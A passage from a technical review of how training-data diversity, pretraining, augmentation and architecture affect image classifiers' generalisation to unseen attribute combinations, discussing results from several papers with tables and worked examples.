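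The table has the same weakness as the experiment with k = n − 1. Removing one pair leaves 3 of 4 combinations in one case and 23 of 24 in the other, so coverage rises with the number of possible combinations. The attribute types also differ, because every pair with a diversity of 16 or more includes colour, which is often easy for networks to learn. To deal with this second problem, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues ran a further experiment using only pairs of colour and shape, and limited the training set to 4, 8, 16 or 24 different combinations. The gap was larger with fewer combinations. Since the attribute types were the same throughout, the change in the number of combinations caused the change in the gap.

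Their models date from 2019 and earlier, and they recommend repeating the test with stronger ones. Kapl and colleagues ran such a test on newer image encoders in 2026, using easy, medium and hard training sets, and the result is consistent with the earlier one.

### From 8 colours to 216

CLEVR-HOPE uses at most eight colours. In *Data Distributional Properties As Inductive Bias for Systematic Generalization*, del Río, Florea and colleagues (2025) used many more. They rendered CLEVR-like scenes with 3 to 10 objects and wrote a description of each scene, such as "small red rubber sphere", with some words masked. A transformer had to fill in the missing words using the image and the rest of the description. The task is therefore closer to question answering than to plain classification.

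Cubes and cylinders each appeared in only some colours during training, while spheres appeared in every colour. Each training set had 75,000 samples, whatever the number of colours. The table shows accuracy for cubes and cylinders, averaged over three runs.

| Colours | Shape, familiar combinations | Shape, unseen combinations | Colour, familiar combinations | Colour, unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
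| 8 | 99.6% | 0.6% | 94.1% | 50.5% |
| 27 | 96.9% | 1.5% | 91.7% | 67.5% |
| 64 | 96.9% | 48.5% | 90.8% | 73.0% |
| 125 | 96.1% | 81.8% | 89.0% | 67.0% |
| 216 | 96.3% | 90.0% | 88.1% | 77.9% |

With eight colours, the model almost never named the right shape for an unseen combination, which again suggests it had learned a rule that allows only familiar ones. With 216 colours, it was right nine times out of ten. Colours became harder to name on familiar objects, as expected with 27 times as many names, but accuracy on unseen combinations rose.

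More samples also helped, but only when there were many colours. With 8 colours, using the whole training set instead of an eighth of it lowered shape accuracy on unseen combinations from 2.1% to 0.6%. With 216 colours, the same increase raised accuracy from 43.3% to 90.0%, and a quarter of the data was enough to reach 81.0%. Similarly, Kapl and colleagues found that extra images helped more when they showed more combinations.

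The result is hard to carry over to image classifiers, partly because the colours get closer together as their number increases. Del Río and colleagues made the colours by dividing each of the red, green and blue channels into equal steps. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, neighbouring settings of a channel are 255 apart with 8 colours and 51 apart with 216. A cube in an unseen colour can then look very similar to a cube in a familiar one, which may explain part of the improvement.

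The model can also learn to link colour and shape from the text. When an object's shape is masked, the description can still include its colour, so the model can learn which shapes go with which colour word and ignore the image. An experiment by del Río and colleagues is consistent with this. They randomly shifted the hue of whole images during training, which should make the visible colour a poor guide to shape. With 8 colours, shape accuracy on unseen combinations stayed below 1% even with the largest shifts. With 64 colours, the largest shifts raised it from 48.5% to 63.8%.

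Limiting the number of colours in each image had a similar effect. del Río and colleagues call a training set "bursty" if its images show at most three colours each, though the set as a whole contains all of them. Colour then does less to distinguish the objects within an image. With 64 colours, limiting every image this way raised shape accuracy on unseen combinations by 14.8 points, to 63.3%. The limit had no effect with 8 colours and slightly lowered accuracy with 125. It also made the model worse at naming colours, by 14.3 points on unseen combinations with 64 colours and by 20.6 points with 216.

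They also tested whether a large number of colours exhausts the model's capacity and so forces it to handle shape and colour separately. If so, a smaller model should generalise better with 8 colours, and a larger model should generalise worse with 216. Instead, shrinking the model with 8 colours reduced shape accuracy on unseen combinations to zero, and enlarging the model with 216 colours raised it from 90.0% to more than 92%.

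### How much colour reveals about shape

del Río and colleagues looked for a single number that predicts how well a training set will work. They used the mutual information between shape S and colour C, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(S; C) = Σ p(s, c) · log [ p(s, c) / (p(s) · p(c)) ]

The sum runs over all combinations. It is zero if shape and colour are independent and grows as colour becomes more predictive of shape. They normalised it by dividing by a term based on the entropies of the two attributes. Across their training sets, the normalised score had a correlation of −0.79 with shape accuracy on unseen combinations, so accuracy tended to be higher when shape and colour were closer to independent.

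The normalisation complicates comparisons between training sets with different numbers of colours. Suppose the three shapes are equally common, half the colours occur on cubes, the other half on cylinders, and all of them on spheres. The mutual information between colour and shape is then 0.67 bits with either 8 or 216 colours, but the entropy of colour rises from 3 bits to about 7.8. If we divide the mutual information by the average of the entropies of colour and shape, the score falls from 0.29 to 0.14, even though colour predicts shape equally well in both cases.

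del Río and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the number of colours fixed and varying how many the cubes and cylinders had in common. Training sets with more shared colours had lower mutual information and led to higher accuracy. Because they set the overlap themselves, this is evidence of cause and effect, although a larger overlap also means the training set covers more combinations. At similar levels of the normalised score, classifiers trained on more colours were still more accurate, so the score doesn't capture everything that matters about diversity.

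### Which objects have to vary

A designer who can't show every object in every setting has to decide which objects to vary. Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*, studied this choice with more realistic objects. They made about 7 million images by placing 3D models, 50 from each of 54 classes, in front of photographs. They controlled position, pose, size, lighting colour and background, and gave each attribute a standard value, such as an upright pose. They trained 11 pretrained networks to name the class, either by fitting only a new final layer or by fine-tuning, which adjusts all the parameters, and tested them on new objects.

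The experiments introduced variation in three ways. When every object varied in some of its images, generalisation improved for all five attributes, but the gaps for pose and size remained large even with half the images varied. When only some objects varied and the rest kept the standard value, the networks did badly if fewer than 25% of the objects varied. At 50%, the gap for some attributes was close to its minimum.

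In these 2022 tests, a little variation in training could be worse than none. The gaps for position and lighting colour were about 5 and 2 points with no variation, but both rose to nearly 40 points when 5% of the objects varied. Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the few objects that varied.

The third way was to vary objects in only half of the classes. The table gives average gaps after fine-tuning, in percentage points.

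| Attribute | No variation in training | Variation in half of the classes |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | 50 | 60 |
| Background | 22 | 46 |
| Size | 20 | 48 |
| Position | 6 | 46 |
| Lighting colour | 3 | 50 |
| Average | 20 | 50 |

A likely reason is that this design creates a spurious correlation. If only 27 of the 54 classes appear off-centre, an off-centre position rules out the other 27 in training. A network that uses this clue will misclassify an off-centre object from any class that was always centred. When nothing varies, position is the same for all classes and gives no clue. This explanation fits the jump for lighting colour, which the networks had handled well before. Only classes very similar to those that varied had smaller gaps.

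Varying one attribute for half of the objects also shrank the gaps for the other attributes, by 1 to 3 points on average. Varying all attributes together shrank the gaps more, especially for pose.

Ibrahim and colleagues also summarise earlier work by Madan and colleagues, who trained convolutional networks on combinations of object category and viewpoint. Training on more combinations also improved accuracy on unseen ones in that work. Separate networks for category and viewpoint did better than one shared network, as one would expect if a shared network tends to merge the two attributes.

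### Representations that add up

Why should more combinations help with the ones that are still missing? Uselis and colleagues propose that they change how the network represents images. The last layers of a classifier work on a vector that earlier layers compute from the image. A linear factorisation exists if the vector for each combination is the sum of one vector per attribute value. For shape i and colour j,

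v(i, j) = aᵢ + bⱼ

The colour vector is then the same whatever the shape, and three corners of a 2 by 2 grid determine the fourth:

v(1, 1) + v(2, 2) − v(2, 1) = (a₁ + b₁) + (a₂ + b₂) − (a₂ + b₁) = a₁ + b₂ = v(1, 2)

Suppose the vectors are (3, 0) for heart, (1, 0) for square, (0, 1) for red and (0, 4) for blue. Adding shape and colour gives (3, 1) for a red heart, (1, 4) for a blue square and (1, 1) for a red square. Adding the red heart to the blue square and subtracting the red square gives (3, 4), the vector for a blue heart, so we can calculate that vector without showing the network a blue heart.

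This is a stronger property than decodability, which only requires that a linear classifier fitted on all combinations can recover the attribute. Suppose the network instead represents each image with four numbers, one for each combination of shape and colour, and sets the matching number to 1 and the others to 0. Shape is perfectly decodable, because a classifier can predict "heart" when either of the two heart numbers is 1. But if the classifier's training set has no blue hearts, the number for blue hearts is always 0 during training, so the classifier can't learn that a 1 there indicates a heart.

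To measure how close a representation f(x) comes to a linear factorisation, Uselis and colleagues apply R², which Schott and colleagues used for predicted attribute values, to whole vectors:

R² = 1 − Σ ‖f(x) − (aᵢ + bⱼ)‖² / Σ ‖f(x) − f̄‖²

Here i and j are the attribute values in image x, f̄ is the average representation, and both sums run over all images. As before, a value of 1 means a perfect fit.

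Small grids produce high R² values even without additive structure. In the example with one number per combination, the best possible sums still give an R² of 2/3. For an n × n grid of unrelated vectors, the expected value is about 2/(n + 1), or 0.18 for n = 10. The formula also compares individual images, so a representation that keeps other information, such as position, gets a lower R² even if shape and colour are perfectly additive.

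Uselis and colleagues also measured the average cosine of the angles between the vectors for one attribute and those for the other. An average near zero is meant to show that the vectors are perpendicular, but it can also occur when positive and negative cosines cancel, so R² is more informative.

### Three phases

They applied these measures to ResNet-50 networks trained with different values of k on Colored MNIST, FSprites, Shapes3D and PUG. The images for the measurement covered all combinations, including the unseen ones, with 100 images each. As coverage increased, they distinguished three phases. The ranges in their main text and in their summary of it don't quite match:

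| Phase | Coverage in the main text | Coverage in the summary | Decoding accuracy | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious features | 0–10% | below 10% | below 80% | about chance |
| Decodable features | 25–75% | 10–75% | 100% | 60–80% |
| Linear factorisation | 75–100% | above 75% | no further rise | above 90% on most datasets |

The main text leaves out the range from 10% to 25%. It also has linear structure beginning to emerge in the middle phase, where the summary has it lacking. Both versions give an R² above 0.8 for the last phase, but one puts the average cosine below 0.1 and the other below 0.2. The boundaries are better read as rough descriptions than as thresholds. The 80.1% on FSprites at 93% coverage shows that a network can be well inside the last range without reaching 90%.

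Colored MNIST has 10 values per attribute, FSprites 14 and Shapes3D 8, so the lowest phase, with coverage of 10% or less, is possible on these datasets only with k = 1, if at all. Each value of one attribute then appears with only one value of the other, so poor results in this phase may reflect ambiguous labels as much as low diversity. PUG is the exception because it has 60 values per attribute, so coverage of 10% corresponds to k = 6.

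Uselis and colleagues chose k themselves, so their comparisons at fixed n show that training on more combinations causes both higher accuracy on unseen combinations and higher R². They don't show that the higher R² causes the higher accuracy, because both follow from the same change in k. Testing that would require making the representation more or less additive without changing the training combinations, then checking whether accuracy changed.

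del Río and colleagues found a similar correlation with a different measure. They subtracted the representation of a red cylinder from that of a red cube, did the same for a green cylinder and a green cube, and computed the cosine of the angle between the two differences. If shape and colour add up, the colour cancels in each subtraction, so the differences are identical and the cosine is 1. They averaged this over 3,500 pairs for each model. The result had a correlation of 0.73 with shape accuracy on unseen combinations. Two studies with different models and tasks thus agree that additive structure and accuracy go together, but in both of them the training data changed as well.

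### When two combinations per value are enough

Uselis and colleagues support the proposed mechanism with a mathematical result. If a representation has an exact linear factorisation, k = 2 is enough to build a linear classifier that correctly classifies all n(n − 2) unseen combinations.

The vectors must also be sufficiently independent, which Uselis and colleagues state as a joint span of dimension 2n − 1. Some such condition is necessary. If the difference between heart and square were the same vector as the difference between red and blue, then heart plus blue would equal square plus red, and no classifier could tell a blue heart from a red square. Uselis and colleagues note that the condition can fail when attributes have many values.

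The proof has three steps:

1. Average the representations of the images for each training combination, and subtract the overall average. Other attributes, such as position, drop out because all their values occur equally often.
2. Each of the 2n training combinations now gives one equation of the form aᵢ + bⱼ = known vector. Solve these for the n shape vectors and the n colour vectors.
3. Build a classifier that separates the part of a representation due to shape from the part due to colour, and compare each part with the vectors from step 2.

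The 2n equations in step 2 are not all independent and don't have a unique solution, contrary to the claim in the proof. Adding a vector t to every shape vector and subtracting it from every colour vector leaves all the sums unchanged, so one of the equations is redundant. The conclusion still holds, because the sums for the unseen combinations don't change either. Requiring the centred vectors of each attribute to add up to zero, as they do elsewhere in the proof, would make the solution unique.

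A more serious restriction is that the result depends on which combinations are in the training set. In the following grid, every value also occurs in exactly two training combinations:

| | Colour 1 | Colour 2 | Colour 3 | Colour 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 1 | train | train | test | test |
| Shape 2 | train | train | test | test |
| Shape 3 | test | test | train | train |
| Shape 4 | test | test | train | train |

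If we now add t to the vectors for shapes 1 and 2 only, and subtract it from those for colours 1 and 2, every training combination keeps its vector, because t either cancels or doesn't appear. But the vector for shape 1 in colour 3 changes by t, and the one for shape 3 in colour 1 changes by −t. Any choice of t fits the training set, so the training set can't determine the vectors for the unseen combinations. This is because it consists of two separate blocks, and no training image combines a value from one with a value from the other.

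The proof avoids this case because it assumes the staggered pattern of the (n,k) design, in which shape 1 shares a colour with shape 2, shape 2 shares one with shape 3, and so on through the whole grid. The result holds because these shared colours link all the values. With exact factorisation, any set of training combinations that links all the values is enough, and the smallest such set has 2n − 1 members. The earlier composition split, with all hearts and all red objects, is an example with n = 3 and five combinations.

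The result also concerns a classifier built by the method in the proof, and ordinary training could find a different one, even when the representations are perfectly additive. The table gives the scores of two linear classifiers on the earlier vectors for hearts and squares. Each classifier predicts "heart" if its score is positive.

| Object | Vector (x, y) | Score x − 2 | Score x − y − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
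| Red heart | (3, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Red square | (1, 1) | −1 | −1 |
| Blue square | (1, 4) | −1 | −4 |
| Blue heart (unseen) | (3, 4) | 1 | −2 |

Both classifiers are right on the three training combinations, but the second also uses colour and gets the blue heart wrong.

Most importantly, the representation must already be additive for the combinations that the classifier has not seen. The result therefore doesn't contradict the basic experiment, where k = 2 on a 3 by 3 grid led to large drops. There, ResNet-50 had to learn both its representation and its final layer from the same six combinations. In the experiments on larger grids, a strong linear factorisation appeared only when the training set covered most of the grid. Two combinations per value could be enough for a network that had learned an additive representation from other images, but the pretrained networks that Uselis and colleagues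 tested had representations that were only partly additive.

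## Pretraining, augmentation and architecture

Pretraining starts from a network trained on other images, so the classifier doesn't have to learn its whole representation from the labelled scenes. Augmentation automatically alters the training images, and architectural methods design the network to represent attributes separately. None of these methods requires new labelled scenes, but some need extra labels for the existing ones, such as the colour of each object when the classifier only has to name its shape.

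### Nineteen methods on the same splits

In 2021, Wiles and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing 19 methods on six datasets. Four of these are simple: dSprites, Shapes3D, MPI3D and SmallNORB, which shows toys under different lighting and from different angles. The other two are Camelyon17, the tumour images from several hospitals, and iWildCam, animal photographs from automatic cameras. The team trained more than 85,000 models because they tried many settings and ran each with five random seeds.

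| Group | Methods | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | ResNet18, ResNet50, ResNet101, vision transformer, fully connected network | Use a different network |
| Rule-based augmentation | ImageNet augmentation, AugMix, RandAugment, AutoAugment | Alter the training images by fixed operations, such as cropping or changing colours |
| Learned augmentation | CycleGAN | Train a second network to change the nuisance attribute |
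| Domain generalisation | IRM, DeepCORAL, domain MixUp, DANN, SagNet | Make the representation independent of the nuisance attribute |
| Adaptive methods | JTT, BN-Adapt | Adjust the weights of difficult images, or the network's internal normalisation |
| Representation learning | β-VAE, ImageNet pretraining | Learn a general representation of images |

No method led under every shift:

| Shift | Best overall | Also helpful |
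|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | CycleGAN | ImageNet augmentation, ImageNet pretraining |
| Low-data drift | ImageNet pretraining | CycleGAN, ImageNet augmentation, most domain generalisation methods |
| Unseen value | ImageNet pretraining, ImageNet augmentation | DANN, CycleGAN, the other rule-based augmentations |

For the first two shifts, Wiles and colleagues averaged each method's percentage change relative to a ResNet baseline. For unseen values, they compared median ranks, which don't show how much better the top methods were than the rest.

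The overall results also do not hold for every dataset. With unseen values, pretraining did best on the four simple datasets, but augmentation or DANN did best on Camelyon17, and the vision transformer or the fully connected network did best on iWildCam. Pretraining also did not help against spurious correlation on Camelyon17. ImageNet consists mostly of photographs of animals and everyday objects, so a network trained on it may have learned little that helps with images of stained tissue.

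DANN, a domain generalisation method, trains a second network to predict the nuisance attribute from the classifier's representation, and trains the classifier to make that prediction fail. If 90% of hearts are red and 90% of squares are blue, a representation that reveals an object's shape also reveals its colour most of the time, so the classifier can't hide colour completely without hiding shape too. Resampling can remove the correlation first, but only if the training set contains images of the rare combinations, such as blue hearts. This conflict may be why domain generalisation helped most under low-data drift and with unseen values, where the nuisance attribute need not be correlated with the label. Even there, it was rarely much better than rule-based augmentation.

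Larger networks had no consistent advantage. The deeper ResNets sometimes performed best, but the vision transformer, which had the highest capacity, often did worse than the others. Wiles and colleagues concluded that one cannot choose the best method from the dataset alone.

### Why an augmentation has to match an attribute

Recolouring objects is a simple augmentation that should help. In the earlier example with two shapes and two colours, the colour rule is right on 90% of the training images. If a program repaints every object red or blue at random, half of the hearts and half of the squares will be red, so the rule's training accuracy falls to 50%.

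Unlike importance weights, repainting works even if the rare cells are empty, because it turns red hearts into blue ones.

If colour is the label, the same program ruins the training set. A red heart keeps the label "red" after the program paints it blue, so the labels no longer contain any information about the visible colour. Repainting therefore requires outside knowledge that colour is irrelevant to the task.

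Wiles and colleagues describe augmentation as an attempt to imitate the process that produces the images. If p̂(x | y) approximates the true p(x | y), training can use the mixture

p_aug = (1 − α) · p_reweight + α · p̂(x | y) · p(y)

Here p_reweight is the resampled training set, p(y) usually gives every combination the same probability, and α is the share of synthetic images. The closer p̂ is to the true process, the better the synthetic images can substitute for missing ones.

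None of the operations that RandAugment combines improved accuracy on every dataset when each was tested separately with unseen attribute values. Inverting the image improved accuracy on dSprites and Shapes3D but lowered it on MPI3D, SmallNORB and iWildCam. Changing the colours was essential on Shapes3D and MPI3D, where the object's colour was the nuisance attribute, but lowered accuracy on the cell images of Camelyon17.

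Their explanation is that a network may waste capacity on learning to ignore variation that isn't relevant to the test. This doesn't fully account for Camelyon17, where colour changes didn't help even though the nuisance attribute is the hospital and hospitals' stains can differ in colour. The changes may have varied colour in the wrong way. Repainting a cube leaves its outline intact, but stains make different parts of a cell visible, so a random colour change could hide signs of a tumour along with signs of the hospital.

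CycleGAN learns from the data how to alter images, so nobody has to choose a rule. For example, it can learn to translate images of red objects into images of green ones and back. But it needs training images with both values, so it has no basis for producing red objects if the training set has none. That may be why pretraining did better under low-data drift and with unseen values.

A learned translation can also change more than the nuisance attribute. If nearly all red objects are hearts and nearly all green ones are squares, a translation from red to green might turn hearts into squares, and the new images would have the wrong labels. CycleGAN's good results under spurious correlation suggest this was not a serious problem on most of these datasets.

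### Classifiers on top of pretrained networks

Later results on ImageNet pretraining are less favourable. In 2025, Camposampiero and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained networks (ResNet-101, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121) and found that they generally did worse on unseen combinations than networks trained from scratch. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the networks trained from scratch also included other designs, such as ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network that was the best ordinary network in the study.

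The tasks also differed. The classifiers in the 2021 comparison had to name one attribute, usually shape, while another varied. Wiles and colleagues suggest that pretraining helped by making the representation insensitive to properties such as scale, position and colour. Camposampiero and colleagues had their networks predict three to six attributes at once, often including these properties. Insensitivity to colour helps when colour is irrelevant to the task but hurts when the network has to name it. This could explain the conflicting results, although neither study tested it.

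Uselis and colleagues examined four pretrained networks in 2025. Two were ResNet-50s, one trained on ImageNet labels and one with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. The third was DINOv2, a later version of DINO that uses a large vision transformer, and the fourth was CLIP, which learns to match images with their captions. They froze each network and trained only a small classifier, called a probe, on its output.

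They first tested how additive the representations were by using the method from their proof to classify the unseen combinations, given two training combinations for each attribute value.

The results depended heavily on the attribute:

| Attribute | Result |
|---|---|
| Colour in Colored MNIST, object hue in Shapes3D | CLIP did best |
| Scale, shape, orientation, type of animal | DINOv2 did best |
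| Background in PUG | All four networks scored above 90% |
| Colour in the MPI3D photographs | All four networks were almost perfect |
| Shape in the MPI3D photographs | All four networks did worse than on colour |

In every dataset, the best network exceeded 90% on at least one attribute, but no network was perfect throughout.

The difference between CLIP and DINOv2 may come from their training objectives. Captions often mention colours, so representing colour helps CLIP match images to captions. DINO-style training teaches a network to produce similar outputs for differently coloured versions of the same photograph, which should make colour less prominent in its representations. The experiment didn't test this explanation, and the two networks also differ in their training images.

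In a second test, Uselis and colleagues trained ordinary probes and varied the coverage of the probes' training set. The table gives accuracy on FSprites. In each pair, the first number is for a linear probe and the second for a probe with two hidden layers.

| Pretrained network | 25% coverage | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 59 / 55 | 67 / 65 | 75 / 75 | 79 / 82 |
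| ResNet-50, DINO | 60 / 67 | 71 / 80 | 76 / 88 | 80 / 92 |
| DINOv2 | 68 / 70 | 78 / 83 | 84 / 91 | 86 / 95 |
| CLIP | 61 / 64 | 70 / 74 | 75 / 79 | 76 / 84 |

Every probe improved as coverage rose. The best one, on DINOv2, went from 70% to 95%, so even with a strong pretrained network, the small classifier on top needed a varied training set. These are best-case figures because they again rely on oracle selection.

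The probe's hidden layers helped more at high coverage. On DINOv2, they raised accuracy by 2 points at 25% coverage and by 9 points at 93%. On the ImageNet network, they lowered accuracy at 25% coverage and raised it at 93%. A more flexible probe can extract information that a linear one can't, but it can also fit more rules that work only for the combinations seen in training. Higher coverage reduces this problem because the training data contradicts more of those rules.

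Uselis and colleagues report that all the pretrained networks did better than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch. On FSprites at 93% coverage, however, all four did better only when the probes had hidden layers. The network trained from scratch scored 80.1%, while linear probes on CLIP and both pretrained ResNets scored between 76% and 80%.

### What the pretraining data already contained

When a probe is trained on top of a pretrained network, an "unseen" attribute value is one missing from the probe's labelled scenes. A researcher can leave red objects out of those scenes, but CLIP's own training images almost certainly included many of them. A good score on red objects could therefore mean that the network generalises to new values, or only that it had already been trained on red objects.

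Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, measured the effect of such prior exposure on CLIP. They studied renditions, which are sketches, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified textures. CLIP recognises objects in renditions much better than older networks trained on ImageNet do, and many researchers had taken this as evidence that CLIP generalises to new styles.

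The experiment had three steps:

1. Mayilvahanan and colleagues started from a version of LAION-400M without near-duplicates, which left about 200 million images. They labelled 19,000 of these by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous.
2. They used most of the labelled images to train classifiers that sorted the whole collection. With strict thresholds, this gave 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions.
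3. They trained CLIP from scratch on natural images alone, and compared it with CLIP models trained on equally many images from the unsorted collection or from a mixture of the two sorted sets.

The table shows average accuracy on test sets with images of the wrong kind removed. Each training set has about 57 million images.

| Training set | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
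| 44 million natural images, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 41 million natural images, 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of the collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

When CLIP was trained without renditions, it was less than half as accurate on them as when it was trained on a random sample, and about 40% as accurate on most of the rendition test sets. The ratio was similar for smaller training sets. So a large part of CLIP's success on renditions came from training on them.

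The many ambiguous images in the random sample, such as collages, do not explain why training on it helped. CLIP did at least as well on renditions after training on the mixed sets, which contain only images that the classifiers confidently sorted as natural or as renditions.

When Mayilvahanan and colleagues started with more natural images, CLIP needed fewer additional renditions to reach the same accuracy on renditions. But a few renditions still helped more than a much larger number of natural images.

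Removing near-copies of the test images from the pretraining data isn't enough to remove their style. An earlier study had pruned the same collection in this way and found that CLIP still generalised well. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues applied their classifiers to the pruned collection, they found that at least 6.4% of its images were still renditions.

This experiment concerns image style rather than an attribute such as colour, so it doesn't show how much prior exposure contributes to the probe results on rendered scenes. CLIP has likely seen similar scenes in pretraining. Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted high-quality computer renderings as natural images, and a collection of this size probably includes many coloured cubes and spheres. To find out whether CLIP can handle a colour it has never trained on, somebody would have to filter its pretraining data by colour.

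### A separate path for each attribute

Architectural methods avoid this problem because they can start from random parameters. The simplest version trains a complete network for each attribute, as in Madan and colleagues' earlier work on category and viewpoint. In 2025, Camposampiero and colleagues tested an improved version of this design, and its average accuracy was 21.38 percentage points higher than ConvNeXt's. But each additional attribute requires another network, which soon becomes impractical.

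They therefore designed Attribute Invariant Networks, which share most of their parameters among the attributes. An image passes through such a network as follows:

1. Each attribute i has its own small encoder hᵢ, which receives the whole image.
2. The output of each encoder passes separately through the same large network m.
3. A small final layer gᵢ turns the result into a prediction for attribute i.

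The prediction for attribute i is therefore

fᵢ(x) = gᵢ(m(hᵢ(x)))

For a blue heart, the shape encoder and the colour encoder both process the image. The large network then runs twice, once on each encoder's output, and the final layers give the shape and the colour.

The aim is for each prediction to depend on its own attribute alone. Camposampiero and colleagues call this attribute invariance and define it as

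fᵢ(t(x)) = fᵢ(x)

for every transformation t that changes only other attributes. For example, repainting the heart should leave the output for shape unchanged.

During training, an error in naming the colour changes the colour encoder, the colour layer and the shared network, but not the shape encoder. If Lⱼ is the loss for attribute j and θᵢ are the parameters of encoder i, then

∂Lⱼ / ∂θᵢ = 0 whenever j ≠ i

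In an ordinary network, by contrast, the first layers have to serve all the attributes at once, which may encourage them to merge attributes.

Camposampiero and colleagues acknowledge that this condition on the gradients doesn't guarantee attribute invariance. The shape encoder can still learn to detect colour if doing so lowers the loss for shape. For example, if every heart in the training set is red, detecting red helps to identify hearts. The design stops the attributes' losses from interfering with each other, but it doesn't remove correlations between attributes in the training images.

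The networks were built from a ResNet-18, with only the first convolutional layer separated. The table shows the percentage of images with unseen attribute combinations for which the networks got every attribute right. It covers four of the six datasets, including I-RAVEN (simple shapes from visual puzzles) and Cars3D (rendered cars).

| Dataset | ResNet-18 | Attribute Invariant Network | Separate networks |
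|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |
| I-RAVEN | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
| Cars3D | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| CLEVR | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |

Across all six datasets, the average gain over ResNet-18 was 23.43 percentage points. Much of this comes from I-RAVEN, where accuracy rose by 55 points, compared with an average of about 17 points on the other five. ResNet-18 is also a weaker baseline than ConvNeXt, so the lead over the best ordinary network is probably smaller.

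Attribute Invariant Networks matched the separate networks on CLEVR but were almost 17 points behind on MPI3D, so sharing the later layers lowers accuracy on some datasets. Even the separate networks failed on about half of the images with new combinations of familiar attributes in Cars3D and CLEVR.

Camposampiero and colleagues report that their design adds 6.4% to 16% to the parameter count for three to six attributes, compared with 300% to 600% for separate networks. The two ranges seem to be counted differently. The overhead of their design works out to 3.2% for each attribute after the first. Counted the same way, separate networks would add 200% to 500%.

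The overhead also counts only parameters, not computation. Because the large network runs once per attribute, predicting six attributes takes roughly six times as much computation as it would with an ordinary network that predicts them all in one pass. Training requires labels for every attribute the network is meant to separate, which are available for rendered scenes but usually not for photographs.

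Simpler changes to ordinary networks were less successful. Camposampiero and colleagues trained some of them for up to 240 times as many steps, in case generalisation emerged late, and replaced their fixed activation functions with learnable ones. Neither change clearly improved performance on unseen combinations.

### A separate representation for each object

In scenes with several objects, an object-centric network such as the DINOSAURv2 encoder can also represent each object with a separate vector. Each vector still has to encode its object's colour, shape and size together, so the network does not necessarily separate these attributes.

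Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*, tested what happens to object-centric representations when one object changes. They trained four kinds of object-centric network without labels on five datasets, including CLEVR and a multi-object version of dSprites. They then froze the networks and trained small predictors to read each object's properties from its vector. This resembles classification, but the predictor describes every object and also estimates numerical properties such as position.

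For the shifted test, the researchers changed one object in each scene. They gave it a random new colour, added a texture in the style of Hokusai's *The Great Wave off Kanagawa*, or inserted a triangle into scenes that had never contained one. They left out predictions that no longer made sense, such as the colour of the recoloured object.

In these 2022 experiments, predictions for the unchanged objects were largely unaffected, but the unaltered properties of the changed object were often much harder to predict. For example, a new colour could impair the prediction of an object's shape or size.

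Dittadi and colleagues then retrained the predictors on representations of the changed scenes and found no significant improvement. If the representations had still held the information in a slightly different form, retraining should have recovered much of it. The shift had apparently damaged the representations themselves.

Changes to the whole scene did more harm. Cropping the images often made the networks much worse at separating the objects, while covering part of the scene with a grey square usually had little effect on separation. Both changes generally made the objects' properties harder to predict, and retraining the predictors helped only slightly.

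It isn't certain that storing objects separately protected the unchanged ones. Dittadi and colleagues saw a similar trend in networks that represent the whole scene in one vector, but these networks often predicted the properties so poorly to begin with that the comparison was inconclusive. The newer object-centric encoders that Kapl and colleagues tested in 2026 still depended on varied combinations in the training data.

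## What the tests can and cannot show

In an attribute shift test, only the attribute frequencies p(y) differ between training and test, so a drop in accuracy must come from them.

It can still come from them in two ways. In-distribution accuracy and shifted accuracy are both averages over combinations, with different weights. If acc(y) is the classifier's accuracy on images of combination y, then

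generalisation gap = Σ [p_train(y) − p_test(y)] · acc(y)

Suppose a classifier gets 95% of large objects right and 80% of small ones, only because small objects cover fewer pixels. If 90% of the training images show large objects, its in-distribution accuracy is 93.5%. On a test with equal numbers of both, it scores 87.5%. This six-point gap would appear even if a balanced training set had produced the same classifier.

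Researchers can measure the effect of training frequencies by training a second classifier on a balanced set of the same size and testing both on the same images. The random split of Schott and colleagues serves a similar purpose. Such a control shows how many points of accuracy a particular network lost on particular images because of a particular change in frequencies. This conclusion is causal, but narrower than most of the interesting claims about classifiers.

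### Choosing which model to test

Uselis and colleagues used oracle selection, choosing among the models from 100 training epochs by their accuracy on the test images. Their scores are therefore upper bounds, so a poor choice of epoch can't explain a low score. A high score shows only that at least one epoch produced a good model. ResNet-50 reached 95.1% on Colored MNIST at k = 8, for example, but a user without the test images might have picked a worse epoch.

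Chance in which images were sampled for the test explains little of this advantage. With 10,000 test images and a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error is half a percentage point. If all 100 models were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would exceed the true accuracy by about 1.25 points on average. Models from the same run make similar errors, so the real inflation is probably smaller. A ten-point difference between epochs is too large to come from sampling alone, so accuracy did rise and fall during training.

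Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured how much the selection rule matters. They compared nine training methods on seven image datasets, each divided into domains, such as photographs and cartoons. They trained on all domains but one, tested on the remaining one, and used one of three rules to choose among 20 random settings of each method. The table gives their results for ordinary training and for IRM, a method meant to learn a representation on which the same final layer works best in every training domain.

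| Selection rule | Ordinary training, seven datasets | IRM, seven datasets | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| A training domain left out for the purpose | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Images from the test domain (oracle) | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

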